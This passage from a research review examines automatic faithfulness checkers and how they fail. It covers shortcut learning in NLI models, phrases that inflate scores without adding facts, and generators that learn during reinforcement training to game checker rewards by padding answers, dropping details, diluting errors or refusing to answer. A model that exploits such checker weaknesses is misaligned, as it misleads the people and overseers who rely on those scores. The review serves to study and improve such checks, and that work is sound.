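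A checker may also have learned the same things as the generator. Zahraei and colleagues gave models the same documents but asked for one of the three NLI labels instead of a summary, a task that is essentially a checker's job and leaves no room for hedging. Across 19 versions of open models, the average gap was 33.0 points on safety-related documents, 13.2 on factual and mathematical ones, and 0.8 on subjective ones. Except on subjective documents, the labels depended heavily on whether the models agreed with the text. These gaps don't measure how often the models would accept a summary that reversed the source, but a model that misjudges what a document supports is a poor safeguard against a generator with the same tendency.

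These were general-purpose models with at least 7 billion parameters. A checker with 110 million parameters, trained only to label pairs of texts, has fewer learned facts to rely on and has not been trained to suppress certain claims. It is probably less likely to share the generator's bias, which would be an advantage over LLM judges, but Zahraei and colleagues did not test any small checkers. A small checker could still share the bias. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 had a gap of 23.2 points when summarising, and several recent checkers start from general models of about that size. Others learn from labels that a much larger LLM produced, and could pick up its bias.

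### Misses that readers would accept

Many of these misses arguably do no harm. Few readers would object to learning that Etna is Europe's tallest active volcano, and entailment was always meant to allow what an ordinary reader would infer. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generic statements can make science easier to understand. Some test items, like the claim about the "Red Devils", have no clearly correct label.

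A stricter checker that rejected every small inference would also raise more false alarms. Among the LLMs that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested, one of the two most common causes of false alarms was failing to recognize that a fact followed from the source. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined 50 sentences that MiniCheck had scored low in LLM summaries of CVs, and most were paraphrases of the CV's content. The sample deliberately included borderline scores, but the paper still advises treating MiniCheck's flags as an upper limit on the amount of unsupported content.

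The reply is most convincing for true background facts. GPT-4o accepted true additions but caught most false ones, which is what many readers would want. But this works only if the checker's knowledge is correct and up to date. If a company has changed its refund policy and the retrieved page covers only part of the new one, a generator might fill in the rest from the old policy. A checker that learned the same old policy could accept the addition, and the customer would have no way to trace it.

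When a summary draws a broader conclusion than its source supports, whether it is harmless for a checker to miss it depends on the reader. Someone curious about diabetes research loses little from a summary that calls dulaglutide effective and safe for young people. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know that the trial compared two specific doses with a placebo and reported results for only 26 weeks.

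## How easily can a checker's score be raised without improving the text?

A checker's score can rise even when the text is no more faithful to its source. If some feature of the wording usually goes with the label "supported" in a checker's training examples, the checker can learn to reward that feature instead of comparing the claim with the source. Even if nobody exploits this, such a checker will give higher scores to generators that use the feature often than to others that are equally faithful.

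### Guessing the label without the source

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI datasets. To create the data, crowd workers read a premise (the equivalent of a source) and wrote three hypotheses (the equivalent of claims): one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. A simple classifier trained and tested on the hypotheses alone chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

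The workers wrote hypotheses in ways that revealed the labels. They often added a word such as "nobody" or "never" to make a hypothesis false. They added a purpose to make one uncertain, so that dogs running through a field became puppies running to catch a stick. They made the premise vaguer to produce a true hypothesis, replacing dogs with animals and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". A model trained on this data can learn to score vague claims higher and negated claims lower, regardless of the source.

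Full NLI models, which also see the premise, seem to have learned some of these patterns too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the others. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and recommends doing the same for every new dataset.

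*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict the labels of LLM-written examples from the hypothesis alone, as they could with crowd workers' examples. Classifiers trained on one LLM's examples did better on other LLMs' examples than on SNLI, so the LLMs probably produce similar patterns. MiniCheck guards against labels being predictable from the claim alone by reusing a claim with different passages.

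Test sets can have a similar flaw. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on HaluEval, which contains errors an LLM was asked to write, and on benchmarks of errors that occurred naturally when models answered from retrieved text. Every detector had an F1 score above 0.8 on HaluEval, and one trained for the task reached 0.996. None reached 0.7 on the natural errors. The nearly perfect score suggests that the requested errors differ from faithful text in some superficial way, although the natural errors may also be subtler.

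### Word overlap mistaken for entailment

Other shortcuts use both texts without comparing their meanings. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three.

| What the model takes as a sign of entailment | Source | Claim it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All the claim's words are in the source | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
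| The claim is an unbroken run of words from the source | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| The claim is a complete clause from the source | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these shortcuts. The training set has 2,158 examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the premise entails the hypothesis, but only 261 in which every word appears and the premise does not entail it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and still use the shortcut elsewhere.

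McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs. Four models trained on MNLI nearly always recognised entailment in that half. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MNLI but got every example wrong that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' results.

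Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data sharply raised most models' accuracy on HANS. To see whether the models had merely learned the templates, the researchers left some types of sentence out of training and tested BERT on those. It handled some well but rejected every passive sentence that entailed the claim, probably because the passive sentences in the added data were all examples of non-entailment and BERT had learned to use the passive as a new shortcut.

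These models are long out of date, but the findings still bear on small checkers, several of which start from close relatives of BERT.

### Examples written to fool the model

ANLI, which helped to train *TRUE*'s model and two of the MiniCheck models, was meant to provide data that would not reward such shortcuts. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each crowd worker a passage and a label and asked for a matching hypothesis that the current model would misclassify. A worker whose hypothesis failed to fool the model saw the model's probabilities and tried again, up to a total of five or ten attempts. Other workers then checked that the successful hypotheses deserved their labels. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data, and workers in the next round had to fool a stronger model. If a model relied on a shortcut, workers were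 meant to notice and write counterexamples until the shortcut stopped working.

Over three rounds, the models became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of examples in the first round to 8–9% in the later two, and the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Some of this improvement came from replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, after the first round.

Training on ANLI helped with some weaknesses much more than others. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but accuracy on a test of word overlap fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.4%. McCoy and colleagues explain that the word overlap test adds "and true is true" to ordinary MNLI hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The same model scored about 91% on MNLI without the added words, so they lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points even after adversarial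 training.

The workers' wording also still made some labels predictable without the passage. RoBERTa scored 48.9% with the passage and 46.3% without it on the second round's test set, and 44.4% and 42.8% on the third's. Guessing would score 33%. Nie and colleagues attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the tests, which contain only examples that had fooled a model. That difficulty explains why the passage helped so little, but not why RoBERTa still beat guessing when it wasn't given the passage.

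### When surface features point the wrong way

NLI models are only one part of a checker, and later checkers have trained on other data too. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace tested whether six methods built or adapted for judging faithfulness also depend on superficial features. The six were the learned version of SummaC; QuestEval, which generates and answers questions; three models trained specifically to score text (AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval); and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge.

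They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from six simple measurements, including how many word pairs and names the summary shared with the source, how many of its words were new, and how much shorter it was. They then applied the classifier to other datasets, mostly of LLM text, and sorted the summaries into easy, medium and hard. A summary was easy if the classifier labelled it correctly and with confidence, hard if the classifier was wrong and not close to undecided, and medium otherwise.

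All six methods distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries best in the easy group and did substantially worse in the hard group. QuestEval and SummaC declined sharply even on medium summaries, while MiniCheck, UniEval and the LLM judge held up better. We would expect this pattern if the methods partly relied on the same features as the classifier. But a summary with the wrong human label is also likely to end up in the hard group, because a classifier that judges it correctly is counted as wrong, as a perfect checker would be. Seo and colleagues found many wrong labels in similar datasets, so some of the decline is probably due to label errors.

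### Corrections and harmless rewording

A more direct test is to change a summary and compare the scores before and after. Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few edits as possible, and had GPT-4 rewrite the uncorrected versions in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. A good checker should score the corrected version higher than the original, and the rewritten versions about the same as the original.

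Only the LLM judge did both consistently. QuestEval's scores showed no meaningful response to the corrections. Most of the specialised checkers overreacted to rewording, and they also gave unfaithful summaries much higher scores when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence from the source. The added sentence was faithful but left the error in place, yet it often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. A checker that averages over sentences is always open to this, because adding a faithful sentence dilutes the error's effect on the mean.

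Rewording could also lower a score unfairly. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to summaries that GPT-4 had rephrased with a negation. For example, one rephrased summary said that an author "did not realize" a test was on a different day, instead of "mistakenly believed" it was on a certain day. The checkers may have learned to give negated sentences lower scores from training data in which negation usually signals contradiction, though the study does not identify the cause.

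*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated this kind of test on science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. AlignScore and the simpler version of SummaC were the least stable. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's scores changed little, except when GPT-4o introduced negations, especially into summaries of judgments.

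MiniCheck's stability is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of its scores had little room to fall. Its average score for the original summaries was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the stories, although experts had written those summaries, and about 0.15 on the scientific papers. On the judgments, its average was between 0.47 and 0.60, which left more room for a drop, and negation had its clearest effect there.

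### Sentences that add no facts

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with text that contained no facts about the source's subject. They used an unfinished phrase about the document, chosen by looking for wording common in highly scored summaries, and a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. They tested each one in place of a summary and at the end of real summaries.

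On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries did, on a scale from 0 to 1, with SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval. Added to a summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. The researchers picked out some striking cases:

| Claim in the summary | Checker | Score before | Score with the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
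| 147 people are in critical condition | SummaC | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| The PlayStation 4's UK release date | AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Water has "structural memory" | MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.49 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the added text would have changed the verdict in the first two cases and nearly changed it in the third. The study reports average scores rather than verdicts, so it does not show how often this happens. Since MiniCheck's scores tend to be near 0 or 1, an average gain of 0.1 probably comes more from large jumps for a minority of summaries than from small gains for all of them.

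The high scores for the phrases alone are the less worrying result, because an unfinished phrase makes no false claim and it is hard to say what score it deserves. Adding the phrase to a summary is a better test, because every original claim is still there and no better supported than before. A checker that scored each sentence separately and took the minimum could not give the longer text a higher score.

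To judge the size of the effect, the researchers compared it with the difference in score between summaries by stronger models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and weaker ones, such as Llama-7B and BART. For the NLI-based and specialised checkers, adding an empty phrase often raised the score by more than switching to a stronger generator. On a leaderboard, a generator that habitually frames its summaries with remarks about the document could therefore outrank a more faithful one that leaves them out.

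One might object that checkers cannot be expected to handle such odd text because they were never trained on it. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these checkers as suitable for any document and summary. The objection is somewhat persuasive for an unfinished phrase, which a good generator would rarely write. It is weaker for complete sentences about what a document covers, which are common in LLM summaries. It is weakest when a checker supplies a training reward, since training can make rare wording common.

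### The LLM judge's own weakness

GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed when the researchers added the empty phrases. It had a different weakness, which they measured with ConflictBank, a collection of claims from Wikipedia. ConflictBank pairs each true claim with a false version and a document altered to support the false version. A judge that follows its instructions should prefer the false claim when the document supports it, as with the source that places France's capital in Berlin.

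With ordinary documents, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in only 0.2% of cases. With altered documents, it scored the true but unsupported claim higher in about 3% of cases, and the average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims shrank.

A rate of 3% is low, but it counts only cases in which the order of the two scores was reversed. A judge could order the scores correctly and still accept both claims, so the share of unsupported claims that pass may be higher. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o overlooked true additions, which also suggests a higher share. The documents in this test also contradicted well-known facts outright, which is rare in news but less rare in fiction, misinformation or recently changed policies.

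GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken it, so its resistance to empty phrases and its 3% error rate don't show how current LLM judges perform. The results for MiniCheck and AlignScore are less outdated, because researchers still use both and have built newer checkers on their models and data.

### Has the rewrite really fooled the checker?

Robustness tests can also make checkers look weaker than they are. If someone rewrites a false claim and the checker then accepts it, the rewriting may have made the claim true.

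*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that the film *Reign Over Me*, released in 2007, was made in 2010. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the year as 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. The checker no longer rejected the claim, and the usual measure would count this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite had dropped the false 2010 date. GPT-4.1's rewrite also changed the verdict, but it kept that date.

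To measure how much this matters, Cen and colleagues took 400 claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes and had the two LLMs rewrite each in five styles. They tested the rewrites on two checkers, based on BERT and Gemma-7B. They counted a rewrite as valid only if the original false claim could still be recovered from it. If N is the number of claims that a checker rejected before rewriting,

valid success rate = (rewrites that change the verdict and keep the claim) / N.

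The usual success rate leaves out the condition about keeping the claim. The table shows both rates for two of the styles.

| Rewriter and style | Checker | Usual success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, more complex wording | BERT | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, more complex wording | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |

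When Mistral rewrote false claims by leaving out details, 294 rewrites got past the Gemma checker, but only one was a valid success. Most of the others had dropped or weakened whatever made the claim false, so a checker may be right to accept them. Some of the checkers' weaknesses were real, though. For example, GPT-4.1 used more complex wording to get about half of the false claims past the BERT checker with the falsehood intact. The usual measure would have ranked Mistral as the more effective rewriter.

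Ordinary quality filters did not solve the problem. Requiring a rewrite to be similar to the original lowered GPT-4.1's rate only from 41.1% to 40.3%, because a sentence can lose the one detail that matters and still closely resemble the original. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 restored the original false claims in 40 invalid successes, and only 9 of the repaired rewrites still fooled the checker.

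The validity test is imperfect. It breaks the original claim into small statements, then uses an NLI model and explicit checks on details such as dates and quantities to determine whether the rewrite entails them. It therefore relies on the same kind of model whose shortcuts such tests are meant to expose. Its results matched human judgements on 87.5% of 400 rewrites, but about a fifth of the rewrites it passed had changed the claim.

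The same standard helps judge the earlier experiments. Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked GPT-4's rewrites, and Mujahid and colleagues relied on an NLI model to check GPT-4o's, so some score changes may correctly reflect errors that the rewriting introduced. This doubt applies much less to the empty phrases, because they leave the original summary's wording unchanged.

### Robustness tests in 2026

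A checker can detect real errors well and still be easy to manipulate. In the test of growing errors by Gharsallah and colleagues, a small NLI model judging separate claims reached a rank correlation as strong as −0.96, where −1 is perfect, while the LLM judges reached −0.70 to −0.86. Ramprasad and Wallace found the reverse order for resistance to empty phrases. Gharsallah and colleagues consider the two findings compatible and argue that a full evaluation needs both tests, though they ran only one.

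*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tests methods of evaluating text in general. A method passes if its average score falls significantly when someone damages the text and does not rise significantly when someone pads or restyles it without adding evidence.

Newer small checkers have had less scrutiny of this kind. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained checkers to give the same verdict on paraphrased texts and raised the average F1 score on LLM-AggreFact to 79.7, from 78.5 for the best existing checker they tested. But they don't report how much rewording still changes the scores. There seems to be no published test of empty phrases on FactCG, FaithLens or the commercial HHEM behind Vectara's leaderboard. FaithLens might behave more like the LLM judge because it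 writes out its reasoning, but that is a guess. FactCG's training data includes MiniCheck's, and it produces a score in much the same way, so there is more reason to suspect that it shares the weakness.

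## What happens when a generator is trained to please a checker?

A checker changes the mix of errors in a generator's text even when nobody tries to fool it, because it removes the errors it can recognise and lets the others through. In an invented example, a generator writes 1,000 answers. An easy error appears in 160 of them, and the checker catches 90% of these. A hard error appears in another 40, and the checker catches 10% of these. The checker also rejects 10% of the 800 faithful answers. The table shows what remains if an operator keeps only the accepted answers.

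| | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers | 800 | 720 |
| Answers with an easy error | 160 | 16 |
| Answers with a hard error | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 772 |
| Share of answers with an error | 20% | 6.7% |
| Hard errors as a share of all errors | 20% | 69% |

Filtering is well worth doing here because it cuts the error rate by two-thirds. But most of the remaining errors are hard ones, so the checker is much less useful for further checking. It caught 74% of the errors in the original answers and would catch only 35% in new answers with the same mix as the accepted ones.

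Training can repeat this selection many times. Suppose that in each round the generator produces each kind of answer in the same proportion as it appeared among the answers accepted in the previous round. Easy errors nearly disappear within a few rounds, but hard errors remain because the checker accepts 90% of them, the same rate as for faithful answers. The error rate settles at 4.8%, slightly above the 4% of answers that had a hard error at the start.

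The outcome is much worse if the checker accepts some errors more often than faithful text. A checker that scores one passage at a time could reject faithful claims that need two passages and accept false ones that reuse the source's words. If the checker in the example accepted 98% of the hard errors, 22% of the answers would contain a hard error after 20 rounds, and 60% after 40. Meanwhile, the checker's acceptance rate would rise from 78% to 95%. Researchers call this pattern *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or started to fall.

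### Rewarding a summariser for entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a real generator this way. They started with a version of T5 that had 11 billion parameters and had already learned to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They then continued its training with a checker's score as the reward. The checker was *TRUE*'s NLI model, which is the same size. For an article x and a summary y, the total reward is

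r = (1 − α) · log P_ent(x, y) + α · log [π_start(y | x) / π(y | x)].

P_ent is the checker's probability that the article entails the summary. π_start is the probability that the original summariser would write this summary, and π is the probability that the generator would write it now. The second term is negative for any summary that the generator has become more likely to write, which penalises the generator for drifting from the original summariser. Its average over the generator's summaries is minus the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without this term, the generator could lose its ability to summarise and write anything the checker accepts, such as a sentence copied from the article.

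The value of α sets the balance between the two terms. If training found the exact optimum, the probability of each summary would be proportional to

π_start(y | x) · P_ent(x, y)^((1 − α)/α).

Two summaries might be equally likely at the start, one with an entailment probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.5. With α = 0.2 the exponent is 4, and the first summary becomes 15 times as likely as the second. With α = 0.1 the exponent is 9, and it becomes about 470 times as likely. A small change in α can therefore make the generator favor summaries with high checker scores much more strongly.

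Roit and colleagues trained one version with each value. The version with α = 0.1 also sampled more varied summaries during training, so α does not explain all of the difference between the versions. Three people rated each of 100 summaries from every version.

| | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters find everything in it supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
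| Raters find it salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The improvement is real, since the raters had no part in the reward and found twice as many summaries faithful after training with α = 0.1. A separate automatic measure based on questions and answers also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. Using the same checker only to remove unfaithful examples from the original training data helped much less, and the raters found 31.3% of the resulting summaries faithful. They found only 23.6% of the journalists' own summaries faithful, so the generator trained with the reward was far more faithful than the text it first learned from.

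### The errors that were left

However, training did not close the gap between the checker and the raters. The checker's acceptance rate was 37 percentage points higher than the raters' before training and 38 points higher afterwards. The raters were strict because their instructions were to answer "no" for any slight deviation, but they were equally strict both times.

These figures can also be used to estimate how far the checker's usefulness fell. Before training, it must have accepted at least half of the unfaithful summaries, because even if it accepted every summary that the raters found faithful, (63.9 − 27.3) / 72.7 = 50%. After training with α = 0.1, this minimum rises to (94.7 − 56.6) / 43.4 = 88%. The estimate is rough, because the acceptance rates come from the whole test set and the ratings from 100 summaries, but the rise is what the selection effect predicts. A checker that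 misses seven out of eight errors is of little use for monitoring the generator trained against it, even if it worked acceptably on that generator before.

Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries from this version that most raters found unfaithful. In 28 of them, the generator had added a small detail, such as a name, number, place or role. One summary called a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador. He was an ambassador to Ireland, but the article didn't give his job. The checker had accepted most of these additions, so training against it didn't penalize the generator for making them. The researchers suspect that the checker was relying on facts it had learned in training, as GPT-4o seemed to do when it overlooked true additions.

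The researchers also tracked summaries of 200 articles through the training of the α = 0.2 version to see what changed when a summary began to pass the checker. They picked out 60 cases in which the checker's verdict changed between one saved copy of the generator and the next, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases, the generator dropped a detail. For example, it first wrote that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park, and later wrote only that they had been arrested. In 13 cases, it replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as changing astronauts having "landed in Florida" to their having "returned to Earth". In 16 it changed the main claim, and in 8 it swapped one person or thing for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

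Leaving out an unsupported detail legitimately makes a summary more faithful, and it seems to have done little harm in these short summaries, since raters found the summaries more salient than before. But an entailment checker equally rewards leaving out a correct and important detail. Roit and colleagues repeated the α = 0.2 training with T5 models of 770 million and 220 million parameters. The larger model's summaries changed little in length, but the smaller model cut too much, learning to write summaries half as long as the journalists'.

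That generator's checker was 50 times its size, so a generator can game a checker much larger than itself. The researchers suggest that larger generators can satisfy the checker and still summarise well. They also suggest that the original version of a larger generator assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective.

### Correct facts that do not answer the question

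Longer answers offer more ways to raise a score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta to write detailed answers to factual questions. The checker was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which split each answer into claims and looked for support in web search results. It therefore tested whether claims were factual, not whether they were faithful. The generator also learned to reason before answering, but the checker judged only the answer. If T is the number of claims and F the number with support, the full reward is

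R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W,

where W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The researchers trained the generator with different combinations of the terms to see what each one did. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate shows how often GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

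| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers much more accurate but lowered their win rate. Adding a reward for detail, meant to prevent short, empty answers, raised both precision and the number of supported claims. The win rate fell further, however, because the generator filled its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and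 then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

The precision term probably encouraged some of this by itself. The 1 in its denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the score depend on length. If all its claims are correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with 50 scores 0.98. Adding true claims therefore raises an accurate answer's score even when the reward has no term for detail.

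Adding the relevance term solved most of the problem. The best win rate, 54.4%, came from combining relevance with precision and leaving out detail. When the researchers included all three terms and gave detail more weight, the win rate fell below 50% again. The relevance judge was the original 8-billion-parameter model, which was no larger than the generator. So a small judge can be useful if it measures something the checker doesn't.

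An entailment checker would have the same problem with answers based on retrieved text. Its input is usually only the source and the claim, so it can't detect that a faithful sentence answers a different question. The generator could even take the extra sentences from the source instead of from general knowledge.

### Diluting an error with easy claims

Padding can also hide errors. A common way to discourage false claims is to penalize a generator by the share of its claims that are wrong. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a medical model with 235 billion parameters, explains that a generator can lower this penalty by adding obvious truths, such as that patients should follow their doctor's advice. Adding ten of these to an answer with ten claims halves the penalty. The researchers also warn that a generator may instead avoid the penalty by writing short, cautious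 answers. They present both as risks and do not measure how often either occurs.

Their alternative groups claims that mean nearly the same thing and counts each group once, so repetition no longer helps. It then gives each remaining claim c a weight w(c) and sets the factual reward to

R_fact = − Σ w(c) · e(c) / Σ w(c),

where e(c) is 1 if the checker refutes the claim or can't find enough evidence for it, and 0 if it finds support. The weights should make an error in a diagnosis count for more than an error in a passing remark. But each weight is the claim's greatest similarity to any one sentence of the answer, and a trivial claim with a sentence to itself is very similar to that sentence. It could therefore get a high weight, and a generator that wrote many *different* easy claims might still dilute its errors.

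The other part of the remedy is to make the factual penalty depend on medical quality. An answer that scores poorly on quality incurs almost none of the penalty, and one that scores well incurs nearly all of it. The generator therefore can't gain by giving up useful content to avoid errors. With both changes, the share of claims that the checker refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share it marked uncertain fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The medical quality score fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1.

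Of the experiments so far, *Baichuan-M3* comes closest to pairing a strong generator with a small checker, but only part of its checker is known to be small. A model with 8 billion parameters extracts the claims, while the model that verifies them searches medical sources and is of undisclosed size. Checking every claim afresh would be too slow, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for similar claims. The researchers acknowledge that it may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. They rely on the weighting to limit the damage, but it is hard to see how weights would correct a wrong verdict about a dose.

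### All-or-nothing rewards

If padding works because it improves an average, one alternative is to give the whole answer a single pass-or-fail score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 or 0. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the whole answer with web documents, and the answer earned 1 only if nothing in it contradicted them.

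The formula for the optimum suggests why an all-or-nothing reward should help. When every accepted answer earns the same reward, training raises their probabilities by the same factor. At the optimum, the generator behaves like the original with the rejected answers filtered out, so hard errors make up a larger share of the errors but do not keep becoming more common. With a graded score, training always favours an answer that scores 0.99 over one that scores 0.95, and it keeps moving the generator towards whatever scores highest, including padding. Real training does not reach this optimum, and a generator learns general habits as well as particular answers, so the all-or-nothing reward makes it harder to game the checker but still possible.

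The experiments support this. Before training, 61.9% of the claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's long answers were wrong. Training on a graded score (the share of claims with support) lowered this to 40.6%, and the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 37.5%. The graded score also reduced general quality much more. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judges the helpfulness of answers, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded score, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, and almost all of the lost claims were wrong ones, since the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

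The all-or-nothing reward still needed the KL penalty. When the researchers cut its weight to a third, the generator wrote answers too short to be useful. Having only two possible rewards was also not enough to prevent gaming, since quality still suffered when they converted the graded score to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. Judging the answer as a whole seems to matter as well.

This reward would be harder to use with a small checker that judges claims separately, because one false alarm would fail the whole answer, as happens when taking the minimum score. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of faithful claims, a faithful answer with ten claims would lose its reward about four times as often as one with two. The generator would learn to write short answers even if it never made an error.

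*Train for Truth* penalises only contradictions, because a web search may fail to find support for a true claim. This avoids many false alarms and suits open questions. In a test of faithfulness, however, it would give full reward to the additions that Roit and colleagues found in their summaries. Penalising unsupported claims as well would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

### Fewer answers, fewer errors

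A generator can also avoid errors by declining to answer. The all-or-nothing reward treats "I don't know" as a success because the reply contradicts nothing. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave that reply to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

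Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, had less success. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to reason more factually, using GPT-4o-mini to split the reasoning into facts and check each one against Wikipedia. The reward was the share of supported facts plus a score for the final answer: 2 if it was correct, 1 if it was a refusal and −1 if it was wrong. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, one model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or 5 of the 300. The improvement came entirely from refusing more often, which helps anyone who would have believed the wrong answers but doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

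In the same experiments, adding the checker's factual reward without the score for final answers raised the share of wrong answers from 74.0% to 80.7%. A chain of true statements can still lead to a wrong conclusion. When the researchers penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers, the model at first refused more often, then went back to guessing, and ended up wrong on 78.7% of the questions.

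A generator that works from a source should refuse to answer only when the source does not contain the answer. But an entailment checker finds no unfaithful claim in "I don't know" whether or not the source contains the answer. The reward needs another term that depends on whether the source answers the question, so that training discourages needless refusals.

### Generators trained against smaller checkers

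Most of these experiments do not test a small checker on a stronger generator, but two others come closer. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer medical questions from retrieved text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Vectara's HHEM to reward the reasoning of small models.

| Experiment | Generator's parameters | Checker's parameters |
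|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | 220 million, 770 million or 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Chen and colleagues, at Meta | 8 billion | 70 billion |
| *Baichuan-M3* | 235 billion | 8 billion to extract claims; verifier undisclosed |
| *Train for Truth* | 4 or 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Ren and colleagues | 7 or 14 billion | Undisclosed (GPT-4o-mini), or 72 billion |
| Ji and colleagues | Mainly 7 billion | About 110 million, 8 billion or undisclosed (GPT-4o-mini) |
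| Nie and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 110 million in HHEM's open version |

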